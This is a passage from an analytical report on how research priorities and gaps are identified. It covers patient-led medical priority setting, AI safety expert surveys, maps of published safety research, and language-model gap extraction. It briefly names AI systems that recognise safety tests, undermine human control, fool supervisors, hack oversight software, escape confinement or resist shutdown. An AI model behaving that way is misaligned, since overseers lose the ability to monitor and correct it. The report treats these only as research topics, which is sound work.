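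Researchers can't vote unless they are also clinicians, patients or carers, and drug companies can't help set the priorities. The Alliance reasons that both already influence what gets studied and may have an interest in the result.

An unusual question can still fail to reach the top ten. For example, an older woman might write that she has stopped going shopping because she is afraid of falling. The information specialist might turn this into a question about fear, or might file it under "How can falls be prevented?", in which case nobody will get to vote on the fear itself. Even if the question about fear is kept, one that matters a great deal to a few people may get fewer votes than one that matters somewhat to many. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, similarly warn that uncertainties in the process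 may influence which priorities emerge.

The Alliance requires partnerships to keep a record that links each original submission to the final list. Anyone looking for questions a field has overlooked would do better to read those submissions than the top ten.

### Comparing the priorities with actual trials

The Alliance grew partly out of a study of osteoarthritis of the knee. Tallon and colleagues (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments and found that 550 (59%) concerned drugs and 238 (26%) concerned surgery. They then ran focus groups and a postal survey to learn what the users of research wanted. Of the 67 survey respondents, 24 (36%) gave the highest priority to knee replacement and 14 (21%) to education and advice.

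Surgery, including knee replacement, already accounted for a quarter of the studies, so the popularity of knee replacement is weak evidence of neglect. The case for education and advice is stronger, because all treatments other than drugs and surgery together accounted for about 15% of the studies. *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, a letter by Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), also supports this case. It reported that 112 people with the condition were using a wider range of treatments than the research literature would suggest.

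Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) made a broader comparison in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, which covered conditions such as asthma, stroke, tinnitus and schizophrenia. They did the same for random samples of trials that recruited patients in Britain and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the corrected figures from their 2015 erratum.

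| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, exercise, psychological therapy, diet, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The difference is large, but the method probably exaggerates it. Partnerships discard questions that reviews have already answered, so a drug with many good trials is less likely to appear among their priorities. The last row also includes priorities with no particular treatment specified, such as how to reduce weight gain in people with schizophrenia, and a drug trial might answer some of these. The trials also covered all kinds of illness, while the priorities came from 14 conditions. If drugs matter less for tinnitus or pressure ulcers than for most illnesses, some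 of the gap is due to which conditions had partnerships.

A study of a single condition avoids this last problem. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* compared research on kidney disease with the top ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis. It found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed any of the ten, whether measured by papers in leading journals, registered trials or funded projects. Four of the ten received almost no attention.

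Crowe and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch besides commercial interest. Drug trials are usually easier to design and interpret than trials of physical therapy or changes to a health service, and researchers may never think of some questions that matter to patients. As an example of the second, they quote Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British group of respiratory researchers. He said that without the asthma partnership, nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much enthusiastic support. A funder then paid for a randomised trial of the exercises.

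Holgate's remark is about support for the subject and doesn't show that researchers had never heard of breathing exercises. The partnership seems to have shown that a known question mattered, which is valuable but easier than finding a question nobody had listed.

Who asks the question also affects what funders pay for. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier study of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly chose among proposals from researchers and mainly funded trials of drugs, often for cancer or heart disease. Health departments more often decided what they needed to know and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness.

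### Rating 105 areas of AI research

In AI safety, surveys have relied more on fixed lists. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. The organisers took their first list mainly from a 2024 review of the challenges posed by large language models, then revised it after consulting about 15 experts. The survey left out governance and research on how AI interacts with society.

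They invited 515 people, and 53 responded. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two scales. Importance meant how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

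$$\text{promise} = \text{mean importance} \times \text{mean tractability}$$

The table gives the six highest scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
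| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact order means little with so few raters. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had chosen 3 instead of 5, its promise would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. The results for monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities are more reliable, because more people rated them and their ratings varied little. O'Brien and colleagues describe the findings as directional.

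The score also depends on the sum of money named in the survey question. Access control, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. A government with $500 million to spend might reasonably rank it much higher. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders who can make larger or longer investments.

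Respondents rated how promising each area was but did not say how much work was already under way, so a highly rated area could already have plenty of researchers. To find neglected areas, a funder would have to compare the ratings with something like the number of papers or spending in each area.

### How the choice of raters can hide neglect

O'Brien and colleagues recruited raters mainly by inviting researchers whose work they had cited as examples of each area. This is a sensible way to find people who understand a subject, but it makes the choice of raters depend on the list of areas. All 105 areas came with at least one example of existing work, so none was completely unstudied. If the organisers had added an area that nobody worked on, they would have had no cited researcher to invite. Researchers may also overrate their own subjects, and the organisers could not check for this because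 the survey was anonymous.

They also dropped 29 areas from the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. The rule is reasonable, since an average of two ratings would have been almost useless, but it works against small fields. At a response rate of about one in ten, around 30 of an area's specialists must be invited to expect three raters, and a badly neglected area may not have that many. Fewer would be needed if people from neighbouring areas rated it too.

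The 29 dropped areas included everything under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Being dropped does not prove that an area is neglected. Fairness, for example, is a large field, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the many machine learning academics among their respondents favoured subjects popular in their own discipline. The organisers noticed the imbalance during the survey and invited 45 more people from the thinly covered categories, but this was not enough. They published the names of the dropped areas, so readers can see that these were left unrated rather than judged unimportant.

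The dropped areas included testing whether AI systems can carry out AI research and development, and preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Other experts later featured both prominently among their priorities.

For each category, the survey also asked whether any important areas were missing. O'Brien and colleagues report that respondents suggested 16 more research directions, and they accept that the original list was incomplete. They don't name the 16, and nobody rated them. They also don't report how many people suggested each one, which would help readers judge how many others were still missing.

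The number is fairly high for 53 people who had just rated a list that experts had already checked. It could be an underestimate, since respondents answered within categories that the organisers had chosen, and a subject outside those categories had no obvious place. But O'Brien and colleagues say the list did not cover work "under active research", so some of the suggestions may have been the respondents' own projects.

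### Rating risks with a larger panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, avoided some of these problems. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round.

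The experts rated 24 kinds of risk instead of areas of research. The list came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

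Assuming no extra effort to reduce the risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. The research area on power concentration that O'Brien and colleagues had to drop therefore concerns one of the risks this larger panel considered most severe.

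Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through conferences, publications, referrals and a public self-nomination form, so the choice of panelists depended less on the list of risks they rated. At least 34 people rated each risk. Self-nominated experts may worry more than others about AI, but this would raise all the scores and have less effect on their order.

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose three main concerns from the whole list, including risks outside their own field. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. They suggest that people may choose risks that come easily to mind, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Putting a question to every expert can therefore help show when a result depends on who rated an item or how they had to rate it.

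AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer harm, shows how a rating scale can obscure a subject even when the survey lists it. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of them to AI systems. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights instead, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. They think the scale probably undercounts harm to animals as well.

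The study measures importance better than the earlier survey, but it can't show which risks get too little research. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was or how much work already addressed it. They also don't describe any round in which experts could add risks to the list of 24.

### Revising priorities after a year of events

For the Singapore Consensus, experts instead meet and agree on a written research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updates the previous year's report with the results of a meeting in May 2026, the second in a series that began in April 2025. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. A section for policy makers arranges the priorities by policy area but gives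 no scores or votes, so readers can't tell how many contributors supported each priority or what they rejected.

The 2025 report had three main parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 report adds societal resilience, which means preparing society to cope when AI fails or people misuse it. Casper and Mindermann say that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They describe resilience as "elevated" to a separate part, so the subject was probably not new to the contributors.

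The new report also highlights three developments of the previous year. Misuse had increased, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Models that anyone can download had become nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Some models could also recognise safety tests or undermine human control, while developers were increasingly using AI to oversee other AI. The report therefore prioritises oversight of automated AI development, which is closely related to the tests of AI research ability that had received too few ratings in early 2025. A companion report covers the risks of AI agents, whose use had grown sharply.

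Repeating the survey each year lets the list change. But Casper and Mindermann attribute most of these changes to visible events, so the list will tend to gain an item after the problem has appeared. This happened in falls research, which gained an item when clinicians began to describe patients who were afraid of falling.

### Which method finds new items

The partnerships started without a list and collected questions from patients, carers and clinicians. O'Brien and colleagues added an open question to a fixed list and received 16 suggestions, all from technical specialists. The Delphi study describes no additions. Open questions therefore produced the items that organisers did not already have, although none of these studies tested both formats on the same subject.

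Whether an open survey finds a particular item depends on how many people answer and how likely each of them is to mention it. If each respondent has a probability *p* of raising the item, the chance that at least one of *n* respondents does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose 40% of older people are afraid of falling, but only one in 20 of them would mention it when asked what research should study. Then *p* is 0.02. A survey of 200 older people would have a 98% chance of getting at least one such answer, and a survey of 53 a 66% chance. If the same survey had gone to 200 falls researchers in 1970, *p* might have been close to zero, and inviting more researchers would hardly have helped.

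Patients can easily notice problems they live with, but they are unlikely to suggest a biological cause that no instrument has detected. Specialists can suggest technical questions that patients would not think of, but they often learn what counts as a question from the existing literature. An open survey of only one group tends to repeat that group's omissions.

The AI surveys mostly asked specialists. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey judged that AI users and members of the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but only people who had worked or published in the field could join the panel. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that future surveys involve the broader public, perhaps through workshops. Workshops that only asked the public to rate the same 105 areas would lose most of the benefit of inviting them.

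## Existing maps of AI safety research

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate how promising 105 areas of AI safety research were, but not how much work each area already had. Several teams have counted that work by sorting published papers into categories. Their maps show different gaps, mainly because the teams chose different reference lists and partly because every search missed some papers.

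### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The term covers technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas and expert advice. They then searched the companies' websites and used a program to find preprints with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers and assigned each to one category, based mainly on its title and abstract.

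| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep performance acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
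| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for reasons people can prove or understand | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
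| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave on purpose, to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm even if a model has the wrong aims | 0 | 0% |

The four largest categories contain 86% of the papers. Two categories are empty, which could happen only because Delaney and colleagues included approaches that academics and civil society groups had explored. Categories derived from the companies' own papers would each have contained at least one paper.

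A shortage of papers may not last, and companies may be doing work that they don't publish. Delaney and colleagues therefore asked whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it to comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They predicted that three areas with few or no papers would remain unattractive to companies:

- **Model organisms of misalignment.** Building a deceptive model could alarm the public, encourage regulation and make it easier to sue the company for negligence if its products later misbehave.
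- **Multi-agent safety.** When systems from several developers cause a failure together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each developer has less reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design.** This research may take many years, and it could require replacing deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. The forecast was tentative. They noted, for example, that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue with them regardless of the incentives.

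### How missing papers changed the map

The first version of the study included only 61 papers because a bug in the code had excluded some that met the criteria. Delaney and colleagues published a correction in September 2024, which raised the total to 80 and cut the number of empty categories from three to two. A year later, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the institute's web page about the study, still gave the old figures. The corrected paper reports 19 interpretability papers in one place and 17 in another.

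The correction did not change which areas Delaney and colleagues expected to stay neglected. But it shows how easily a small error can create a gap. Suppose that companies have published *k* papers in an area and a search has a probability *r* of finding each one. If the search finds or misses each paper independently, the chance that the area looks empty is

$$(1-r)^k$$

The original search found at most 61 of the 80 papers, or 76%. At that rate, an area with one paper would look empty 24% of the time and an area with two papers 6% of the time. An area with 31 papers would almost never look empty.

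Even the corrected search missed papers. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study. He estimated that the data left out about half of DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. He listed three missing papers, along with two blog posts he thought were comparable to Anthropic updates the study had counted. He also listed two papers that would count under a broader definition of interpretability, arguing that Delaney and colleagues had defined research on human feedback very broadly.

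Delaney replied that most of the papers had not come up in either search, because their titles lacked the chosen terms and the company's website did not link to them. He accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers, since that would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently. He had counted the Anthropic updates because Anthropic's website called them papers, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

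Delaney was right not to add papers for only the company whose employee had complained. He could have invited researchers at all three companies to suggest missing papers and applied one rule to every suggestion. Letting each company decide what counts as a paper also makes their totals hard to compare, because a company with a looser definition will appear to do more research.

Adding all five of Conmy's papers would raise interpretability's share only from 24% to 28%. Similar omissions matter much more in multi-agent safety, where the count was zero. DeepMind has a team that works on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its staff had published tests of whether AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues knew of this work, but it fell outside their search for several reasons. For example, the title of one paper, *Melting Pot 2.0*, contained none of their search terms.

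This example also shows why the formula above is too optimistic. Searchers choose terms that are common in work they already know, so they are more likely to miss papers from a subject with its own vocabulary. The areas that look emptiest may therefore be the ones where the search misses the largest share of papers.

Other readers questioned what the counts meant. Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. Another commenter asked why control was not among the areas likely to stay neglected, since it had no papers and offered companies little obvious benefit. Delaney and colleagues had reasoned in their paper that companies would probably adopt control if outsiders showed that it worked. But the same could be true of safety by design, so the forecast depended on judgement as well as the counts.

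### A second map with different gaps

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, mapped a much wider field. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies and six American universities. They kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "robustness", which removed about half. They then used a language model to check whether each remaining paper concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178.

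The model also sorted these papers into eight categories, including alignment, testing, ethics and bias, and risks after release. Strauss and colleagues do not report comparing its labels with human ones. They also name the model differently in different parts of the paper, so anyone repeating the classification would have trouble knowing which model to use.

The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. To look for gaps in research on models after release, Strauss and colleagues searched all 9,439 papers for words related to eight topics, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They divided credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each organisation. By this count, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers concerned any of the eight topics. Companies had nine papers on medical settings and eight on misinformation,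 while universities had 53 on each. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them.

The missing research on relationships is a plausible gap, because families had already sued a chatbot company over teenagers who harmed themselves after forming romantic attachments to its bots. But the search could have missed relevant studies. Its terms for effects on behaviour included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of agreeing with its user), and a study of lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night might contain none of them.

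The 4% figure is also hard to interpret without a measure of importance. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits as evidence that these risks are serious, which supports doing more research but doesn't show whether the right share is 5% or 25%. Companies also monitor product use and may keep the results private, so the gap may be smaller than published research suggests. University researchers usually can't see those records, which could explain why they publish little on some of the topics even if they consider them important.

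The citation counts also had errors. The data included an early version of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, but not the paper's roughly 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations in total, so this omission left out more than two-fifths of the correct total.

Despite these errors, the two maps differ mainly because of what each team set out to count.

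| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Three companies | Five companies and six universities |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Subject | Technical work on building systems that avoid large-scale harm | Technical and policy work on safety and reliability, before and after release |
| Safety papers | 80 | 1,178 |
| Main gaps | Model organisms, multi-agent safety, safety by design | Medicine, finance, misinformation, effects on behaviour, copyright |

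Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney's data for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the maps partly describe the same research. The earlier map would exclude a study of whether a chatbot gives patients bad advice, so it would not show that such studies were rare. Because the later map has no category for model organisms or safety by design, it would not show a shortage of either.

Where the lists overlap, the results are similar. Strauss and colleagues considered their findings on companies' priorities broadly consistent with the earlier ones. One of their categories covered the safety of AI agents, including interactions between agents, and they described such work as "notably absent" from the companies' research.

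That is the best evidence here on Delaney's forecast, and it supports the prediction about multi-agent safety. But it extends the original period by only eight months and cannot test the predictions about model organisms and safety by design. Testing the whole forecast would require sorting the companies' papers from 2025 and 2026 into the original 11 categories. Until someone does that, Delaney's figures are best read as a record of what companies published up to mid-2024.

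The teams also explain the gaps differently. Delaney and colleagues looked only at corporate incentives. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. Counting papers can't show which explanation is right, because either cause could produce the same pattern.

### Thirteen problems and the research on each

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety covers academics, independent researchers and non-profit groups as well as companies. The 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, covers the year to 30 November. It sorts about 800 links into research agendas, meaning bodies of work with similar methods, aims or people.

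Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the problems each agenda would help to solve if it succeeded. The list amounts to a simple gap map with one column.

| Problem | Research agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals that a system learns in training may go wrong in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be disastrous | 24 |
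| A superintelligent system could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| The transition to powerful AI should be fair and should not concentrate power | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to negotiate with a superintelligent system | 3 |
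| A system with a humanlike mind or goals could still be dangerous | 3 |
| Someone else may release an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
| A plan that would work may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The list of problems comes from one that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published in August 2023. The reviewers call it "noncanonical" and say it reflects one view of the field. Using an existing list kept the reviewers from choosing problems to suit the research they had found. But none of the 13 problems is about risks from many AI systems interacting, the area in which Delaney and colleagues found no papers. The 2025 edition has a new section on multi-agent research, so the reviewers knew such work existed. A reader looking only at the 13 problems could not tell whether there was too much or too little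 multi-agent research.

The one empty row is weak evidence of neglect. Twenty-six agendas address the danger that an AI system could fool its supervisors, and some of them might also help people check a complex plan. The reviewers call their matching of agendas to problems a "best guess", so another team might have filled the row. The count for unsafe systems that someone else releases first is low because much of the work on that problem concerns policy, which the review leaves out.

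The numbers are also counts of agendas, and don't measure the effort behind each one. An agenda may be a single tightly organised project or the enormous, leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting their outputs. A problem with three large agendas could therefore be getting more attention than one with 13 small ones.

According to its *Methodology*, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety drew on preprints that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and posts on two online forums. It also used links from other people's reading lists, social media and conferences. Ten of the reviewers' friends in the field then read the draft, and the reviewers asked 50 specialists to check the parts they knew best.

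The reviewers admit that they tried to include early, ill-defined work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning subjects on which someone can already write a paper. This seriously limits the review's usefulness for finding unlisted questions. A review of falls research that relied on established terms and well-known researchers would probably have missed the fear of falling when it was still a puzzling complaint in a few patients.

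The reviewers used language models to sort through more than 3,000 links but found that the models systematically left out relevant work. A model then removed only the links it classified as clearly irrelevant, and people went through the rest again by hand. The reviewers warn that a paper's or researcher's absence from the result is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

They also tried to have an AI rebuild the categories from the papers themselves, which might have revealed a cluster of research that nobody had named. They say only that the results "weren't very good" and that automatic clustering was disappointing too. They published no test of how accurately the models could find gaps, and models have improved since 2025, so this is weak evidence about what current ones can do. Even a perfect set of categories built from existing papers would have no empty ones, because each category would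 be based on work someone had already done.

### Using ethics research to check safety research

A list of topics from a neighbouring field can reveal topics that a field's own specialists have all overlooked. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares AI safety with AI ethics, which has concentrated on harms such as discrimination and unfair automated decisions. It covers 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Because safety has no equivalent conferences of its own, the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

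They then listed the risks for each field, with 60 categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them coded every title and abstract using the list for that paper's field, then coded them all again using both lists together. The second round showed how often safety researchers worked on risks from the ethics list, and vice versa.

The analysis of words and categories revealed large differences between the two fields. Ethics researchers did most of the research on people's inability to challenge automated decisions, the collection of data without consent, the use of algorithms to manage workers, and the unequal effects of AI's environmental costs. Safety researchers did most of the research on AI agents that collude, outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involved the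 people a system affects in their research, while safety researchers almost never did.

Some of the differences are a sensible division of labour. If ethics researchers already study how algorithms manage warehouse workers, safety researchers may not need to. An apparent gap in one field's portfolio can therefore disappear when the two portfolios are combined. The comparison is more useful for finding questions that neither field studies, perhaps because each assumes the other is responsible for them.

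One such question is whether a safeguard against one harm makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that learning both privately and robustly is harder than doing either alone. They recommend systematic studies of such conflicts, which would fill a combination gap. They also found very little work connecting the two fields' concerns about failures involving many AI systems, such as collusion or shared weaknesses.

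To measure how much the fields engage with each other, they used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score the full text of nearly every paper. It classified 95.4% of them as disengagement, meaning that they neither discussed the other field in any depth nor combined its concerns with their own. Another 72 papers put the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

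The exact figures are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the model had initially placed outside the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent test. They checked only 100 of the roughly 3,400 disengaged papers. If the model had misclassified just 2% of that group, the number of papers that engage with the other field would rise by about 40%, though the great majority of papers would still be disengaged.

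The comparison can identify a question missing from one field's list when researchers in the other field have already named it. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built both lists from published papers, so a risk that neither field had studied would be missing from both, however thoroughly the papers were coded.

### Missing practices

A field can also study every topic on a list and still neglect an important kind of work. Among the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counts 644 on attacking AI systems and 518 on defending them, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

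The ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. A review of one type of attack cited more than 34 attack papers for each defence paper, while reviews of particular defences mostly cited defences. Zhang also acknowledges that companies may use defences they never publish. Delaney and colleagues had the same concern about robustness, since explaining a defence can help attackers get around it. The imbalance in published work is therefore easier to establish than an imbalance in all work, including what goes unpublished.

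*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) used a list of research practices drawn partly from open science and from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study.

| Practice | Papers showing it |
|---|---|
| Discussing remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Reporting worst cases or hostile tests | 4 of 10 |
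| Meeting the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 |
| Meeting the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Citing independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

Only four of the ten papers reported worst cases or hostile tests, and all four were about robustness or about deliberately trying to make models misbehave. The other six were about human feedback or interpretability. A map of topics would count all ten as coverage, although other researchers might not have confirmed the main claim of any of them.

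Ten papers are too few to establish how common a practice is. Navaie used a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of proportions that fit a small sample. When a coder finds no examples among *n* papers, the top of the interval is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For ten papers the upper limit is 27.8%, so the share of alignment papers with independent verification could be more than a quarter. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers, in which a second coder will check the first coder's work. If that study also found no examples among 30 papers, the limit would fall to 11.4%.

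Navaie overstates the evidence in arguing that the pilot is enough to show that independent verification cannot be common. The interval accounts for chance in choosing the papers, but not for coding mistakes or for how the study defines verification. A paper can cite only replications and outside audits that took place before it was published, and other teams usually try to replicate a result after reading about it. To find those attempts, Navaie would also have to search the later papers that cite each of the ten.

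## Software that searches papers for gaps

Some teams that mapped AI safety research used language models to sort papers. The Shallow Review's reviewers also asked a model to work out the categories, but were disappointed with the results. Other researchers have built software that looks for gaps directly.

A program can search papers for gaps by collecting those that authors state, such as "no trial has tested this exercise in people with dementia". It can also infer unstated gaps from a paper's evidence, or propose a link between two subjects that no paper has connected. Anyone can check a stated gap by rereading the paper. Inferred gaps and proposed links are harder to score because nobody has a complete list of right answers, so researchers usually test programs against questions that scientists came up with independently.

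### Collecting the gaps that authors state

Scientists often signal a gap with a stock phrase such as "remains unknown" or "further research is needed". Early programs searched for such phrases, and later ones learned from sentences that people had labelled. Boguslav (2023), in *Revealing and Exploring the Literature's Known Unknowns*, distinguishes these stated gaps, or "known unknowns", from "unknown unknowns", which nobody has yet explored. A program that extracts sentences can find only known unknowns.

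In *GAPMAP*, Salem, White and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on stated and inferred gaps. For stated gaps, they used 286 paragraphs from biodiversity assessments, in which people had labelled 657 gaps, and labelled sentences from 1,786 papers on COVID-19. In the biodiversity test, an extracted statement counted as correct if its wording was close enough to that of a labelled gap. Precision is the share of extracted statements that were correct, and recall is the share of labelled gaps that the model found. The last column gives results from a separate test of inferred gaps.

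| Model | Biodiversity: precision | Biodiversity: recall | COVID-19: labelled gaps found | Inferred gaps: hidden sentences matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 85% | 61% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 26% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 78% | 43% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 86% | 40% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 80% | 76% | 39% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81% | 59% | 17% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 53% | 17% | 31% |

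The newest of these models, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so current models would probably do better. Salem and colleagues raised GPT-4o's recall on the biodiversity paragraphs from 42% to 65% by splitting long passages into pieces of at most 1,000 words.

The COVID-19 papers were harder, partly because they often indicated a gap with a surprising number or a contrast instead of a stock phrase. The labellers marked only one gap in each section, although many sections contained several, so Salem and colleagues did not penalise a model for extra statements. The COVID-19 figures therefore measure only recall.

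The models' lists of gaps overlapped only partly. Together, the seven models found 75% of the labelled COVID-19 gaps, compared with 61% for GPT-5 alone. Four of the best models extracted about 1,140 of the same additional statements, but each also extracted many that the others did not. In the biodiversity paragraphs, the models shared 913 statements, and another 843 came from only one model. Because those 843 are more than two and a half times the number of labelled gaps, many were probably mistakes, gaps that the labellers had passed over, or the same gap with different start or end points.

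Salem and colleagues recommend combining several models, which should raise recall, although models from different companies may still miss the same things. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave leading models 1,125 questions based on real research projects. The best models from four companies tended to succeed and fail on the same kinds of task, and they often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. The models were not asked to find gaps, but the result suggests that their searches for gaps may not be independent. Capture-recapture assumes independence when it uses the overlap between searches to estimate how many items remain unfound.

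Extraction mainly finds gaps that are already listed, or that could be listed because an author has written them down. This can still help a committee whose own list is incomplete. A program that read Marks and Bebbington's 1976 paper could have alerted falls researchers to the fear of falling, though a year earlier it might have had no sentence about the fear to extract.

### Inferring gaps that authors leave out

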